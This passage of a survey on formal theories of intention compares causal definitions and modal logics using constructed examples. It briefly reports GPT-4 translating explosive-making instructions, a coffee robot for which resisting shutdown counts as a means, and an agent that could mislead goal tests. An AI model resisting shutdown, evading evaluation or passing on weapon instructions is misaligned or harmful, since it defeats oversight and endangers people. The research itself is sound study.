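| The civilians die | −4 | 10 − 4 = 6 |
| The factory is destroyed | 10 | (no factory) |
| The enemy surrenders | 10 | 10 |

If the deaths were guaranteed whether or not he flew, the terror bomber would have no reason to fly, because the deaths would bring about the surrender. The tactical bomber would still need to fly to destroy the factory.

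But the terror bomber doesn't need anyone to die. He only needs the enemy to believe that the civilians are dead. Suppose we split the result of the bombing into three variables: whether the bombs hit the town, whether the civilians die, and whether the enemy believes they have died. If the belief follows from the hit and not from the deaths, fixing the deaths is worth −4 to him, as it is to the tactical bomber. Under this definition, he then intends to hit the town and to make the enemy believe that the civilians are dead, but does not intend to kill them.

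Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner face the same problem with a runaway trolley that is about to kill five people. An agent can divert it onto a loop of track, where it will hit one man, whose body will stop it. If the model has separate variables for hitting the man and for his death, the agent intends the first but not the second. If there is only one variable, she intends his death. They suggest using a single variable if she cannot imagine hitting him without killing him. This rule coherently describes her state of mind, but it would be odd to judge an agent more leniently because she could imagine the man surviving.

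The choice of variables also affects whether ordinary means count as intended. By the definition, Ann intends to reach the fork, because if an intervention puts her there whatever road she chooses, the policy "take the motorway, but turn towards the harbour if I am ever at the fork" is worth 9. But if the modeller treats passing the lighthouse as the step that leads to the fork, the same calculation shows that she intends to pass the lighthouse. To avoid this, the model needs separate variables for driving along that stretch of road and for passing the lighthouse.

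The definition can also miss an intended end when fixing the means guarantees that end. Suppose a student gets 10 units of utility from good grades and 10 from a job that good grades will bring her, and studying costs her 1, so studying is worth 19. If we fix the good grades, she gets the job as well, and not studying is worth 20. If we fix only the job, not studying is worth 10. The grades therefore form the only minimal set, and she does not count as intending to get the job, although the job alone would have been reason enough to study. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner deal with this by adding a variable for the sense of accomplishment she gets from good grades, and assigning the grades' 10 units to that variable instead. She then counts as intending to get the job too, although only the description of her situation has changed.

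### Fixing an outcome only where it matters

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, keep the basic idea but apply it to a whole policy, within the agent's own model of the world. They also object to Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's condition about particular values, which picks out the best possible value. In their example, an algorithm recommends videos and gains utility when the user keeps watching. Sometimes the user falls asleep with the app running, which is the best possible result for the algorithm but one it has no influence over. Under the condition, the algorithm counts as intending the user to "watch" while asleep, but not to watch while awake.

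The remedy is a *contextual intervention*, which fixes a variable in some settings and leaves its equation alone in the others. The agent *intentionally causes* an outcome in a given setting if that setting belongs to a minimal set of settings where fixing the outcome would remove her reason to prefer her policy. A setting where the user is asleep does not belong to such a set, because he would "watch" whatever the algorithm did.

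For Ann, fixing the ferry outcome in the three settings where only the harbour branch is clear is enough to raise the motorway's value from 6 to 9. She therefore intentionally causes herself to catch the ferry in those three, compared with taking the motorway. In the other six, both routes are clear and she would have caught it anyway. Compared with staying at home, she intentionally causes it in all nine. This seems right as an account of what her choice achieved, but it doesn't describe what she had in mind when she set out, because her state of mind was the same in every setting.

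The approach does well with the video games, where its results fit Bratman's view. When playing is compared with not playing, the player intentionally hits target 1 in the settings where only his first shot is on target, and target 2 in those where only his second is. He does not intentionally hit both in any setting.

Ward and colleagues prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, then her decision is an *actual cause* of it in her own model. Roughly, this means that the outcome would not have happened if she had decided otherwise. She therefore cannot intentionally cause rain that she expects to fall whatever she does, which resolves the difficulty with Cohen and Levesque's definition.

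The same theorem gives a less natural result when someone else would have brought about the outcome anyway. Suppose Ann posts a letter, knowing that her brother would otherwise have posted it. The theorem implies that she does not intentionally cause the letter to be posted. A defender of the definition could say that she must have had some other reason to post it herself, such as saving her brother the trip.

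Chisholm's nephew does not intentionally kill his uncle with the car, because the model represents the agent's beliefs, and the nephew believes that the pedestrian and his uncle are two different people. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner discuss a climber who is about to let go of a rope, knowing that his companion will fall, and is so upset by the thought that he lets go accidentally. They count an action as intended only if the agent had at least two options, and they argue that the climber had no alternative at that moment. This seems right, and it is also relevant to the man whose nervousness makes him shake, but the modeller has to know already that nerves took away the agent's choice.

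A quick check also uses only the model's diagram, in which arrows run from each variable to those it directly influences. An agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a path of arrows leads from her decision through the outcome to her utility. If no path leads from the lighthouse to anything Ann values, she cannot intend to pass it. But a path does not prove that she intends the outcome, because that also depends on the numbers in the model. Ward and colleagues use a coffee-fetching robot to show how the check identifies means, since getting beans, working the machine and resisting shutdown can all lie on the path to fetching coffee.

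### Several decisions, and plans for later

The definition is stated in terms of whole policies, so it applies to Markov decision processes and, like the intention-quotient, avoids contradictory verdicts on what Ann intends as she leaves home. Ward and colleagues think that using whole policies meets another of Ashton's requirements, that an agent intends a result of her future actions only if she is committed to those actions.

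But the model contains only one decision, the choice of policy. Ward and colleagues leave the case of several separate decisions to future work. If someone leaves home meaning to turn towards the harbour but reconsiders at the fork, they make two decisions, and the definition doesn't cover the second.

The definition also does not cover plans that the agent has not acted on. Ward and colleagues define the intention with which an agent acts, which they distinguish from an intention for the future. If Ann has decided to visit the island next month but has not thought about how to get there, she has no policy to compare with alternatives. Bratman's cyclist is a harder case. He intends to stop at the bookstore, but the policy he will follow is to ride past on automatic pilot. The definition uses only the policy he follows, so under it he does not intend to stop.

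### Testing for intention without knowing the utilities

So far we have assumed that we know what the agent wants, but the best-action test was meant to find that out. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that people do not have complete utilities and probabilities, and that it is unclear whether maximising expected utility is the right rule.

Ward and colleagues therefore give a second definition that refers only to behaviour. We fix an outcome, let the agent respond and see whether its policy changes. If the policy changes, and no smaller intervention would have changed it, the agent intended the outcome. They prove that the two definitions agree if the agent adopts the best policy after any intervention, and abandons its old policy when an alternative becomes just as good. The second assumption matters for Ann, whose two roads tie at 9 once the ferry outcome is fixed. If she still takes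 the coast road out of habit, we will wrongly conclude that she did not intend to catch the ferry.

One demonstration of the method reinterprets earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. One agent had trained only on levels with the coin at the far right. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the agent, it still ran to the right-hand end, so getting the coin had not been its reason for going there. Another agent, trained with the coin in various places, changed course, so it counts as intending to get the coin.

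Ward and colleagues also tried the method on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. They "fixed" an outcome by adding to the user's message:

| Situation | Change to the message | GPT-4's response | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| User fears a heart attack and asks about chewing aspirin; GPT-4 tells him to call for help and not treat himself | An ambulance is already coming | Recommends aspirin | It intended him to get medical help |
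| GPT-4 has instructions to make the user say "banana", and hints at a yellow fruit | User says "banana" | Stops hinting | It intended him to say "banana" |
| Same instructions | User says "apple" | Keeps hinting | It did not intend him to say "apple" |

In another version, the instructions added that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 first tried to get him to say "monkey" and, once he had, moved on to "banana".

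These are individual conversations, with no sample sizes or success rates, so they illustrate the method but do not show how reliable it is. In the banana conversations, the researchers had given GPT-4 the goal themselves, so recovering it was a useful check but taught them nothing new.

In the last example from Ward and colleagues, a user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making an explosive, and it did. When he added that he already knew how to make the explosive, and named it, GPT-4 refused. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended him to learn how to make it. Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until he named the explosive, in which case it did not intend to teach him. Or it may have known all along, and the new wording may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm. In either case,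 the added sentence did more than guarantee the outcome. This is a general problem with using messages as interventions, because an agent usually learns more from a message than the one fact it is meant to convey.

An informal proposal reverses the test that guarantees the outcome. We tell the agent that its chosen action will *not* achieve the outcome, and see whether it switches to the next best way. If it does, we block that one too, and so on. The longer the agent keeps adapting, the more strongly we attribute the goal to it. On this view, an intention is a pattern in what the agent would do across hypothetical situations. Ann takes the motorway if she hears that the harbour branch is closed, but does not change her route if she hears that the lighthouse has gone. The procedure measures persistence, which the other test leaves out. But like the best-action test, it immediately rejects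 any agent that does not begin with the surest action. An agent that knows about the test could also mislead us.

### More than one agent

*Causal games* extend causal models to several agents, each with their own decisions and utilities, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition carries over to them. With several agents, it matters when we intervene. Suppose Ben plans to ask the crew to wait for Ann. If we intervene to guarantee that Ann catches the ferry, but only after both have chosen their policies, Ben still goes to ask. If we intervene before they choose and Ben knows, he has no reason to ask, and any other effects of his asking disappear too. This can change the values of Ann's alternatives, and therefore whether she counts as intending an outcome.

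### Can goals be measured at all?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that models of this kind cannot measure goals objectively. They mainly criticise a measure that Matt MacDermott, one of Ward's co-authors, developed with others in 2024. It measures how well we can predict an agent's decisions by assuming it is optimising a given utility function. A mouse that heads straight for cheese scores highly for the goal of getting cheese, unlike one that wanders at random.

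Some of their objections concern goals that are out of reach. If there is no cheese in the maze, every path is equally good for finding it, so a wandering mouse behaves as well as possible. MacDermott et al. had already proved that a system cannot be goal-directed towards something it cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that whether a system can affect something depends on how we set up the model. These cases cause little difficulty for the definitions of intention. The mouse does not intend to get cheese if no policy in its own model leads to any, but it can if it wrongly believes there is some.

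Their objection about detail is harder to answer. Does the mouse want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry? Similarly, Ann may want to catch this particular ferry, or to reach the island this evening by any boat. We could test this by guaranteeing that a friend's boat will take her across. If she then stays at home until her friend's boat leaves, she did not need the ferry itself. But we can always draw finer distinctions, and we can test only those that the model has variables for.

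Rajcic and Søgaard also consider two mice that choose at the same time, where each mouse's best move depends on what the other will do. They argue that this makes the model's graph circular and the calculation intractable. They point out that game theory's ways around this require strong assumptions about the players, and that the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a serious practical limit for large groups, but not for two people choosing a ferry.

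Looking inside the agent may not settle the question either. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to identify the task from a network's weights. The classifiers did no better than chance. They conclude that networks can achieve the same goal in so many ways that it leaves no recognisable trace. However, they tested only the raw weights of simple networks. The work they criticise is based on *activations*, the values a network computes while running, which could reveal a goal even if the weights do not.

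They conclude that a measure of goal-directedness describes how well a model fits a system, not a property that the system has by itself. They propose observing how agents behave in realistic simulations instead. They are open to the reply that such measures are useful even if they rest on simplifying assumptions, as long as researchers make those assumptions clear. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner had already accepted that intention depends on the model, as they think causation does.

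This dependence is easier to accept if the model is supposed to be the agent's own. Whether the terror bomber distinguishes between killing the civilians and making them seem dead is then a question about him, and his other plans may help answer it. Suppose he learned that the civilians had survived but the enemy believed them dead. If he would bomb again, he wanted them dead, but if he would not, he may have cared about their deaths only because of the fear they caused.

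## Does intending one thing mean intending what follows from it?

Ann intends to have a tooth filled. She has never heard of anaesthetics, so she is sure it will hurt, but she does not intend to be in pain. This example, which goes back to Cohen and Levesque, is now a standard test for logics of intention. The causal definitions pass it, because Ann would still have a reason to go to the dentist if she were going to be in pain whether or not she went. Most logics of intention make no such comparison. They represent what Ann intends as a set of possible worlds, which makes it hard to avoid counting the pain as intended.

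### Why possible worlds bring consequences with them

In the simplest definition, Ann intends *p* if *p* is true in every world where her intentions succeed. If Con is the set of these worlds, she intends *p* exactly when Con ⊆ *p*.

If *q* follows logically from *p*, *q* is true wherever *p* is, so *p* ⊆ *q*. If Ann intends *p*, Con is contained in *p* and therefore in *q*, so she also intends *q*. A tautology is true in every world, so she intends all tautologies. Logically equivalent propositions are the same set of worlds, so she cannot intend one without the other.

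Some of these results are welcome. In *A Question-Sensitive Theory of Intention*, Beddor and Goldstein note that it sounds irrational to intend to ski at Zermatt and Chamonix this winter without intending to ski at Chamonix. But they also give counterexamples. William III intended to avoid war with France, which entails avoiding nuclear war with France, yet he did not intend to avoid nuclear war because he had no concept of it. Police who intend to arrest whoever committed a murder do not intend for the murder to have happened.

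Assuming ideal reasoners doesn't justify this feature in a logic of intention, though logicians often defend it that way in logics of belief. Police who intend to arrest a murderer may know that they can do so only if there has been a murder, but they don't intend the murder.

### The filling and the pain

The pain is not a logical consequence of the filling, so whether Ann intends it depends on how Con relates to her beliefs. Beddor and Goldstein describe a dilemma. Suppose every world in Con must be one that Ann believes possible. If she believes she can have the filling only if she makes an appointment, she makes one in every world in Con, so she intends to make one. This is the means-end coherence that Bratman wanted. But she is also in pain in every world in Con, so she intends the pain. By the same reasoning, she intends everything she believes, including that the Western Roman Empire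 fell in 476.

Alternatively, we could require only that Con contain *some* worlds she believes possible. Con can then include a world with a painless filling, so she doesn't have to intend the pain. But it can also include a world where she gets the filling without an appointment, so she doesn't have to intend to make one.

Rao and Georgeff's logic uses a version of the second option. As with the rain, Ann need not intend the pain, because her intention-accessible worlds can include one that she does not believe possible. However, for the same reason, she need not intend the means either, and she still intends every tautology and every logical consequence of what she intends.

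Cohen and Levesque use persistence instead. Because Ann is sure the filling will hurt, pain is one of her goals in their wide sense. But if the dentist offers her an anaesthetic, she stops expecting pain and drops that goal, without believing that she has achieved it or that it has become impossible. Pain is therefore not a persistent goal, and she does not intend it. Tautologies cannot be persistent goals either, because an agent must believe that a persistent goal is not yet true. For the same reason, the police do not have a persistent goal that there has been a murder.

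But if nobody mentions an anaesthetic, Ann goes on expecting pain until the drilling starts. She therefore keeps the goal until she believes she has achieved it, so by the definition, pain was a persistent goal all along. Whether she has a persistent goal in the waiting room depends on what happens later, as with the two travellers and the drizzle.

### Consequences under the best-action test

The best-action test compares probabilities, so it behaves quite differently. The cases and figures below were invented for this report to try out Chetcuti-Sperandio and colleagues' 2020 rule.

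As before, all Ann's actions make a tautology equally likely, so she does not intend it. Whether she counts as intending the pain depends on how likely pain is if she stays at home. Suppose she is certain to be in pain today if she goes to the dentist, and has a 0.6 chance of toothache if she stays at home. Going is then the only action that maximizes her chance of pain, so she counts as intending it. If the tooth is certain to ache at home too, the actions tie and she does not count as intending the pain, even though her attitude to it is the same in both cases.

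An agent can also intend something without intending what logically follows from it. Suppose one road leads only to the ferry terminal, while a slower road also passes the marina, where Ann might get a lift on Ben's boat.

| Ann's choice | Catches the ferry | Catches the ferry or gets a lift | Does neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal road | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Marina road | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

If Ann takes the terminal road, she counts as intending to catch the ferry but not as intending the broader outcome of catching the ferry or getting a lift. This is partly right, because someone who only wanted to get across would have taken the marina road. But the terminal road is also the best way to avoid crossing, so Ann counts as intending both to catch the ferry and not to cross at all.

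Hein Duijf's 2018 logic similarly does not require an agent to intend all the logical consequences of her intention, according to *Logics of Responsibility* (Ramírez Abarca, 2023). Duijf calls an action admissible for an intention if no other action is strictly better suited to fulfilling it. He omits the requirement because an agent usually can't find one action that is admissible both for her intention and for all its logical consequences.

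### Intentions that do not fit together

The test also allows an agent to intend two things separately without intending both together. Suppose Ann has to decide how she and Ben will travel to the ferry. They can take separate roads or take the bus together. On 80 per cent of days, exactly one of the roads is jammed, and it is equally likely to be either one. On the other days, both are clear. The bus arrives in time on half of all days.

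| Ann's choice | Ann catches it | Ben catches it | Both catch it | At least one catches it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate roads | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Bus together | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If they take separate roads, Ann counts as intending to catch the ferry and intending that Ben catch it, but not as intending that they both catch it. She even counts as intending that they *not* both catch it, because the chance of that is 0.8 if they take separate roads and 0.5 if they take the bus.

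No single plan could fulfil these three intentions, so by Bratman's standard it is irrational to have them all. But Ann may have decided sensibly. Perhaps someone has to get across to feed a cat, and taking separate roads guarantees that someone will. Her actual aim also passes the test, but the test does not distinguish it from the three that were not her aim.

*Agglomeration* is the principle that someone who intends *p* and intends *q* also intends both together. Steven Sverdlik objected in 1996 that it would give each of us one enormous compound intention. In an example that Beddor and Goldstein take from Goldstein's earlier work, Ana intends to ski at each of fifteen resorts this winter, but she may not intend to ski at all fifteen, because she knows that she tends to plan too much. If she had an independent 0.95 chance of getting to each, she would have only a 0.46 chance of getting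 to all of them. Goldstein suggested that intention comes in degrees, and that we count as intending whatever we intend to a high enough degree.

This would not rescue the best-action test, though. Ana's fifteen intentions are unlikely to succeed together, but Ann's three cannot.

### Listing what the agent intends

Konolige and Pollack (1993) argue in *A Representationalist Theory of Intention* that the usual kind of modal logic is unsuitable for intention. In that logic, an agent intends whatever is true throughout a set of worlds. They want the objects in the model to represent the agent's state of mind more directly. Ramírez Abarca classifies their theory as a form of *neighbourhood semantics*.

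In basic neighbourhood semantics, a collection *N* of propositions replaces the single set Con, and Ann intends *p* exactly when *p* itself belongs to *N*. Suppose *N* contains only the proposition that Ann has the filling. Then she does not intend to be in pain, and she does not intend the disjunction "Ann has the filling or buys a hat" or any tautology. *N* can also contain two propositions without containing their conjunction, unless we add a rule requiring it. But propositions are still sets of worlds, so two equivalent propositions are the same set, and Ann cannot intend one without the other.

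The basic version avoids unwanted consequences because it requires an agent to intend almost nothing that follows from her other intentions. For example, it allows Ana to intend to ski at both Zermatt and Chamonix without intending to ski at Chamonix. We therefore need further principles that specify which consequences a rational agent has to intend.

Other logics limit intention to propositions that the agent is aware of or has the mental resources to consider. This helps with the William III example. But Khaitovich and Özgün (2025) point out in *Hyperintensional Intention* that an agent can be fully aware of a consequence and still not intend it. Ann may think about the pain all morning without intending it.

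### Intention as an answer to a question

Beddor and Goldstein look for the missing principles in deliberation. To form an intention is to settle the question of what to do. They represent this question as a *decision problem*, which divides a relevant set of worlds into cells, one for each course of action the agent is considering. A proposition is *defined* on the decision problem if, within the relevant set, it is true in every world of some cells and in no others. An agent intends *p* if two conditions hold:

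- *p* is true in every world in Con.
- *p* is defined on her decision problem.

Suppose Ann is deciding whether to make an appointment and whether to have the filling, so her decision problem has four cells, one for each combination. Whether she is in pain is not defined on this decision problem, because her tooth may or may not ache if she does not have the filling. She therefore does not intend the pain, although she is in pain in every world in Con. Similarly, William III could not deliberate about avoiding nuclear war, and the police cannot sensibly deliberate about whether there has been a murder, so neither proposition is defined on the corresponding decision problem.

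To preserve means-end coherence, Beddor and Goldstein require every world in Con to be one the agent believes possible. They also add a *Causal Constraint*, which says that if *p* is defined on the agent's decision problem, so is anything she believes to be a necessary means to *p*. Ann therefore has to intend to make the appointment, but she doesn't have to intend to be in pain. They justify the difference by pointing out that we can seriously consider only a few things at once. Thinking about the means makes us more likely to succeed, but thinking about the side effects does not. This explains why Ann can ignore the pain once she has decided to go, but it is less convincing while she is still deciding, when the pain may be her main consideration.

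Beddor and Goldstein discuss this problem using the example of someone who considers the hangover while deciding whether to drink. If Ann's cells are "appointment, filling and pain" and "none of these", the pain is defined on her decision problem and she intends it. They suggest building the decision problem only from acts that she believes will help to satisfy her desires overall. Making an appointment and having the filling qualify, but being in pain does not. They offer this as one possible account, without committing to it. It excludes the pain, but it relies on a causal distinction between what serves Ann's ends and what merely follows from pursuing them, which the causal definitions were meant to supply.

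The choice of relevant worlds also matters. One option they mention is the set of worlds the agent believes possible. But suppose Ann believes she will be in pain if and only if she has the filling. The two propositions are then true in exactly the same worlds within that set, so the pain is defined whenever the filling is, and she counts as intending the pain. To avoid this, the set must include some worlds she does not believe possible, such as one with a painless filling.

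Peet (2023), in *Contrastive Intentions*, responds to the puzzle of side effects by proposing that we intend one action *rather than* some alternative. Ann may intend to have the filling rather than leave the tooth alone, but the question of whether she intends the pain is incomplete until we name the alternative.

### When conjunctions lose their parts

Beddor and Goldstein's first definition can also fail to count a consequence as intended when we want it to. Suppose Ana's decision problem has only two cells: "ski at both Zermatt and Chamonix" and "do not ski at both". Skiing at both is defined, but skiing at Chamonix is not, because she skis there in only some worlds in the second cell. She could therefore intend to ski at both without intending to ski at Chamonix.

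They solve this by giving every sentence a *subject matter*, which is also a division of worlds into cells. The subject matter of a simple sentence is the question of whether it is true, and negating a sentence doesn't change its subject matter. The subject matter of both "*p* and *q*" and "*p* or *q*" combines the questions of whether *p* and whether *q*. A sentence is now defined only if the decision problem settles every question in its subject matter.

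Ana's two-cell problem no longer allows her to intend to ski at both resorts. If she intends this on another problem, she also intends to ski at Chamonix, to ski at Zermatt, and to ski at one or the other. Intending *p* and intending *q* also implies intending "*p* and *q*" (agglomeration), because a decision problem that settles *p* and settles *q* also settles "*p* and *q*". But if Ann intends to catch the ferry, she intends to "catch the ferry or buy a hat" only if she is also deciding whether to buy a hat.

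An agent still intends some tautologies under this definition. If Ann is deciding whether to catch the ferry, she intends "I catch the ferry or I don't", because that sentence is defined and true everywhere. She does not intend the corresponding tautology about the weather. Under the earlier definition she intended all tautologies, because together the cells cover every relevant world.

### Telling equivalent propositions apart

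Even when a logic includes subject matters, two simple sentences that are true in the same worlds have the same one, so Ann cannot intend one sentence without intending the other. Khaitovich and Özgün argue that a logic of intention should be *hyperintensional*, meaning it can distinguish such sentences.

In one of their examples, a citizen knows that the monarch always spends tax money on ceremonies, so she knows that she pays her taxes if and only if her taxes fund ceremonies. She intends to pay her taxes, but she may not intend to fund the ceremonies. In another, a railway clerk has 48 tickets, one for each train leaving from two platforms over 24 hours. Each train has a code, and a customer asks for train (2;13). The clerk knows that this train leaves from platform 2 at 13:00, but he intends only to hand over the ticket with that code. Under Beddor and Goldstein's definition, he also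 intends to sell a ticket for a train from platform 2, because that proposition is true in every world of certain cells and in no other worlds.

Khaitovich and Özgün represent decision problems as objects with no internal structure. Two problems *a* and *b* can combine into a larger one, *a* ⊕ *b*, and *a* is part of *b* if adding *a* to *b* changes nothing. A function *s* gives, for each proposition, the problems that it would help to solve. If a proposition helps to solve a problem, it also helps to solve any larger problem that includes it. The main rules are:

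- *s*(not-*p*) = *s*(*p*)
- *s*(*p* or *q*) = *s*(*p*) ∩ *s*(*q*)
- *s*(*p* and *q*) = all combinations *a* ⊕ *b*, where *a* is in *s*(*p*) and *b* is in *s*(*q*)

Given the other conditions on *s*, the last two sets are always the same. If *f*(*w*) is the problem the agent is trying to solve in world *w*, and *R*(*w*) is the set of worlds where her intentions in *w* succeed, she intends *p* exactly when

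*R*(*w*) ⊆ *p* and *f*(*w*) ∈ *s*(*p*)

Their model for separating equivalent propositions has one world, in which *p* and *q* are both true, and three problems (*a*, *b* and their combination *c*). The agent is trying to solve *a*, with *s*(*p*) = {*a*, *c*} and *s*(*q*) = {*b*, *c*}. She intends *p* but not *q*, although they are true in exactly the same worlds. We can treat the filling and the pain the same way by letting *a* be the problem of what to do about the tooth.

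In this logic, an agent still never intends both *p* and *not-p*, and she intends "*p* and *q*" exactly when she intends each. If she intends *p*, and *q* follows necessarily from *p*, she intends *q* provided that *q* helps to solve her decision problem. She always intends ⊤, a symbol for pure truth with no subject matter, but she intends "*p* or not-*p*" only if *p* helps to solve her problem. Khaitovich and Özgün prove that their axioms yield exactly the inferences that hold in all such models.

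Khaitovich and Özgün explain the citizen's case by saying that she controls whether she pays her taxes but not how the monarch spends the money. One could object that she can stop her taxes from going on ceremonies by not paying them, though she can't pay them and still keep them from being spent that way. Khaitovich and Özgün mention theories on which control depends on what explains an outcome, which would help here because the monarch's choice is part of why the money goes on ceremonies. But they leave a formal account of control to future work, and for now the modeller has to decide which problems a proposition helps to solve.

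The logic also has nothing like the Causal Constraint. If *s* did not connect the appointment with Ann's problem, she could intend to have the filling and know that she must make an appointment without intending to make one. We could add a condition to rule this out.

### Intentions as open sets

Ramírez Abarca counts more of what follows from an intended outcome as also intended. He works in *stit* ("seeing to it that") logic, where an agent sees to it that *p* if her present choice guarantees *p*. *A Stit Logic of Intentionality* presents the same approach, which deals with the intentions an agent has at the moment of choosing.

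Let *X* be the set of situations that Ann cannot rule out before she chooses. A *topology* on *X* is a collection of subsets of *X*, called *open sets*, that includes *X* and the empty set. The overlap of any two open sets is also open, and so is the union of any number of them. Each non-empty open set represents an intention. Ann intends *p* if *p* is true throughout some non-empty open set.

The model also requires any two non-empty open sets to overlap, a condition called *density*. If *p* is true throughout one such set and *q* throughout another, both are true throughout the overlap, which is also a non-empty open set. So if Ann intends *p* and intends *q*, she intends both together, and she cannot intend both *p* and not-*p*. If she intends *p*, she also intends every logical consequence of *p*, because it is true wherever *p* is. She intends all tautologies, because they are true throughout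 *X*, which is an open set.

Whether she intends the pain depends on how certain she is that fillings hurt. Suppose *X* contains three situations: a painful filling, a painless filling, and no filling and no pain. If the non-empty open sets are *X* and the set of the first two situations, she intends the filling but not the pain. But if she is certain that fillings hurt, *X* does not contain the painless filling. The smaller open set then contains only the painful filling, so she intends the pain too.

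*A Stit Logic of Intentionality* defends this result by pointing out that most versions of the side-effect problem concern consequences the agent merely believes will follow. If a filling hurt in every possible situation, and Ann knew this with absolute certainty, could she really intend the filling without intending the pain? I think she could, because she still would not do anything to make sure that it hurt.

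The police example is also a problem for this defence, because the police could not arrest a murderer if there had been no murder. The stit logic implies that agents intend everything they already know before they choose. The police knew there had been a murder, so by this definition they intend the murder.

In this logic, an agent does something *intentionally* only if she sees to it that *p* and intends to see to it that *p*. Bratman's player hits a target through skill, but his choice does not guarantee a hit, so by this definition he doesn't hit it intentionally.

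### The four inferences compared

| Account | Intends tautologies? | Intends logical consequences? | Intends *p* and *q* together if she intends each? | Intends believed side effects? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible worlds, with Con inside her beliefs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rao and Georgeff | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily |
| Cohen and Levesque's persistent goals | No | Not if she already believes them | Not if they come true at different times | Only if she goes on expecting them |
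| Best-action test | No | Not always | Not always | Depends on her other options |
| Basic neighbourhood semantics (Konolige and Pollack's approach) | Only if listed | Only if listed | Only if listed | Only if listed |
| Beddor and Goldstein, with subject matters | Only about what she is deciding | Only about what she is deciding | Yes | Only if defined on her decision problem |
| Khaitovich and Özgün | ⊤, and those that bear on her problem | Only if they bear on her problem | Yes | Only if they bear on her problem |
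| Ramírez Abarca | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if she is certain of them |

Under both the best-action test and neighbourhood semantics, an agent can intend two things without intending their conjunction, but for different reasons. In neighbourhood semantics, we can add a rule that the list must contain the conjunction of any two propositions on it. We cannot simply add this rule to the best-action test, because it would contradict the test's results. If Ann and Ben take separate roads, the rule would imply that Ann intends that they both catch the ferry, but under the test she intends that they do not both catch it.
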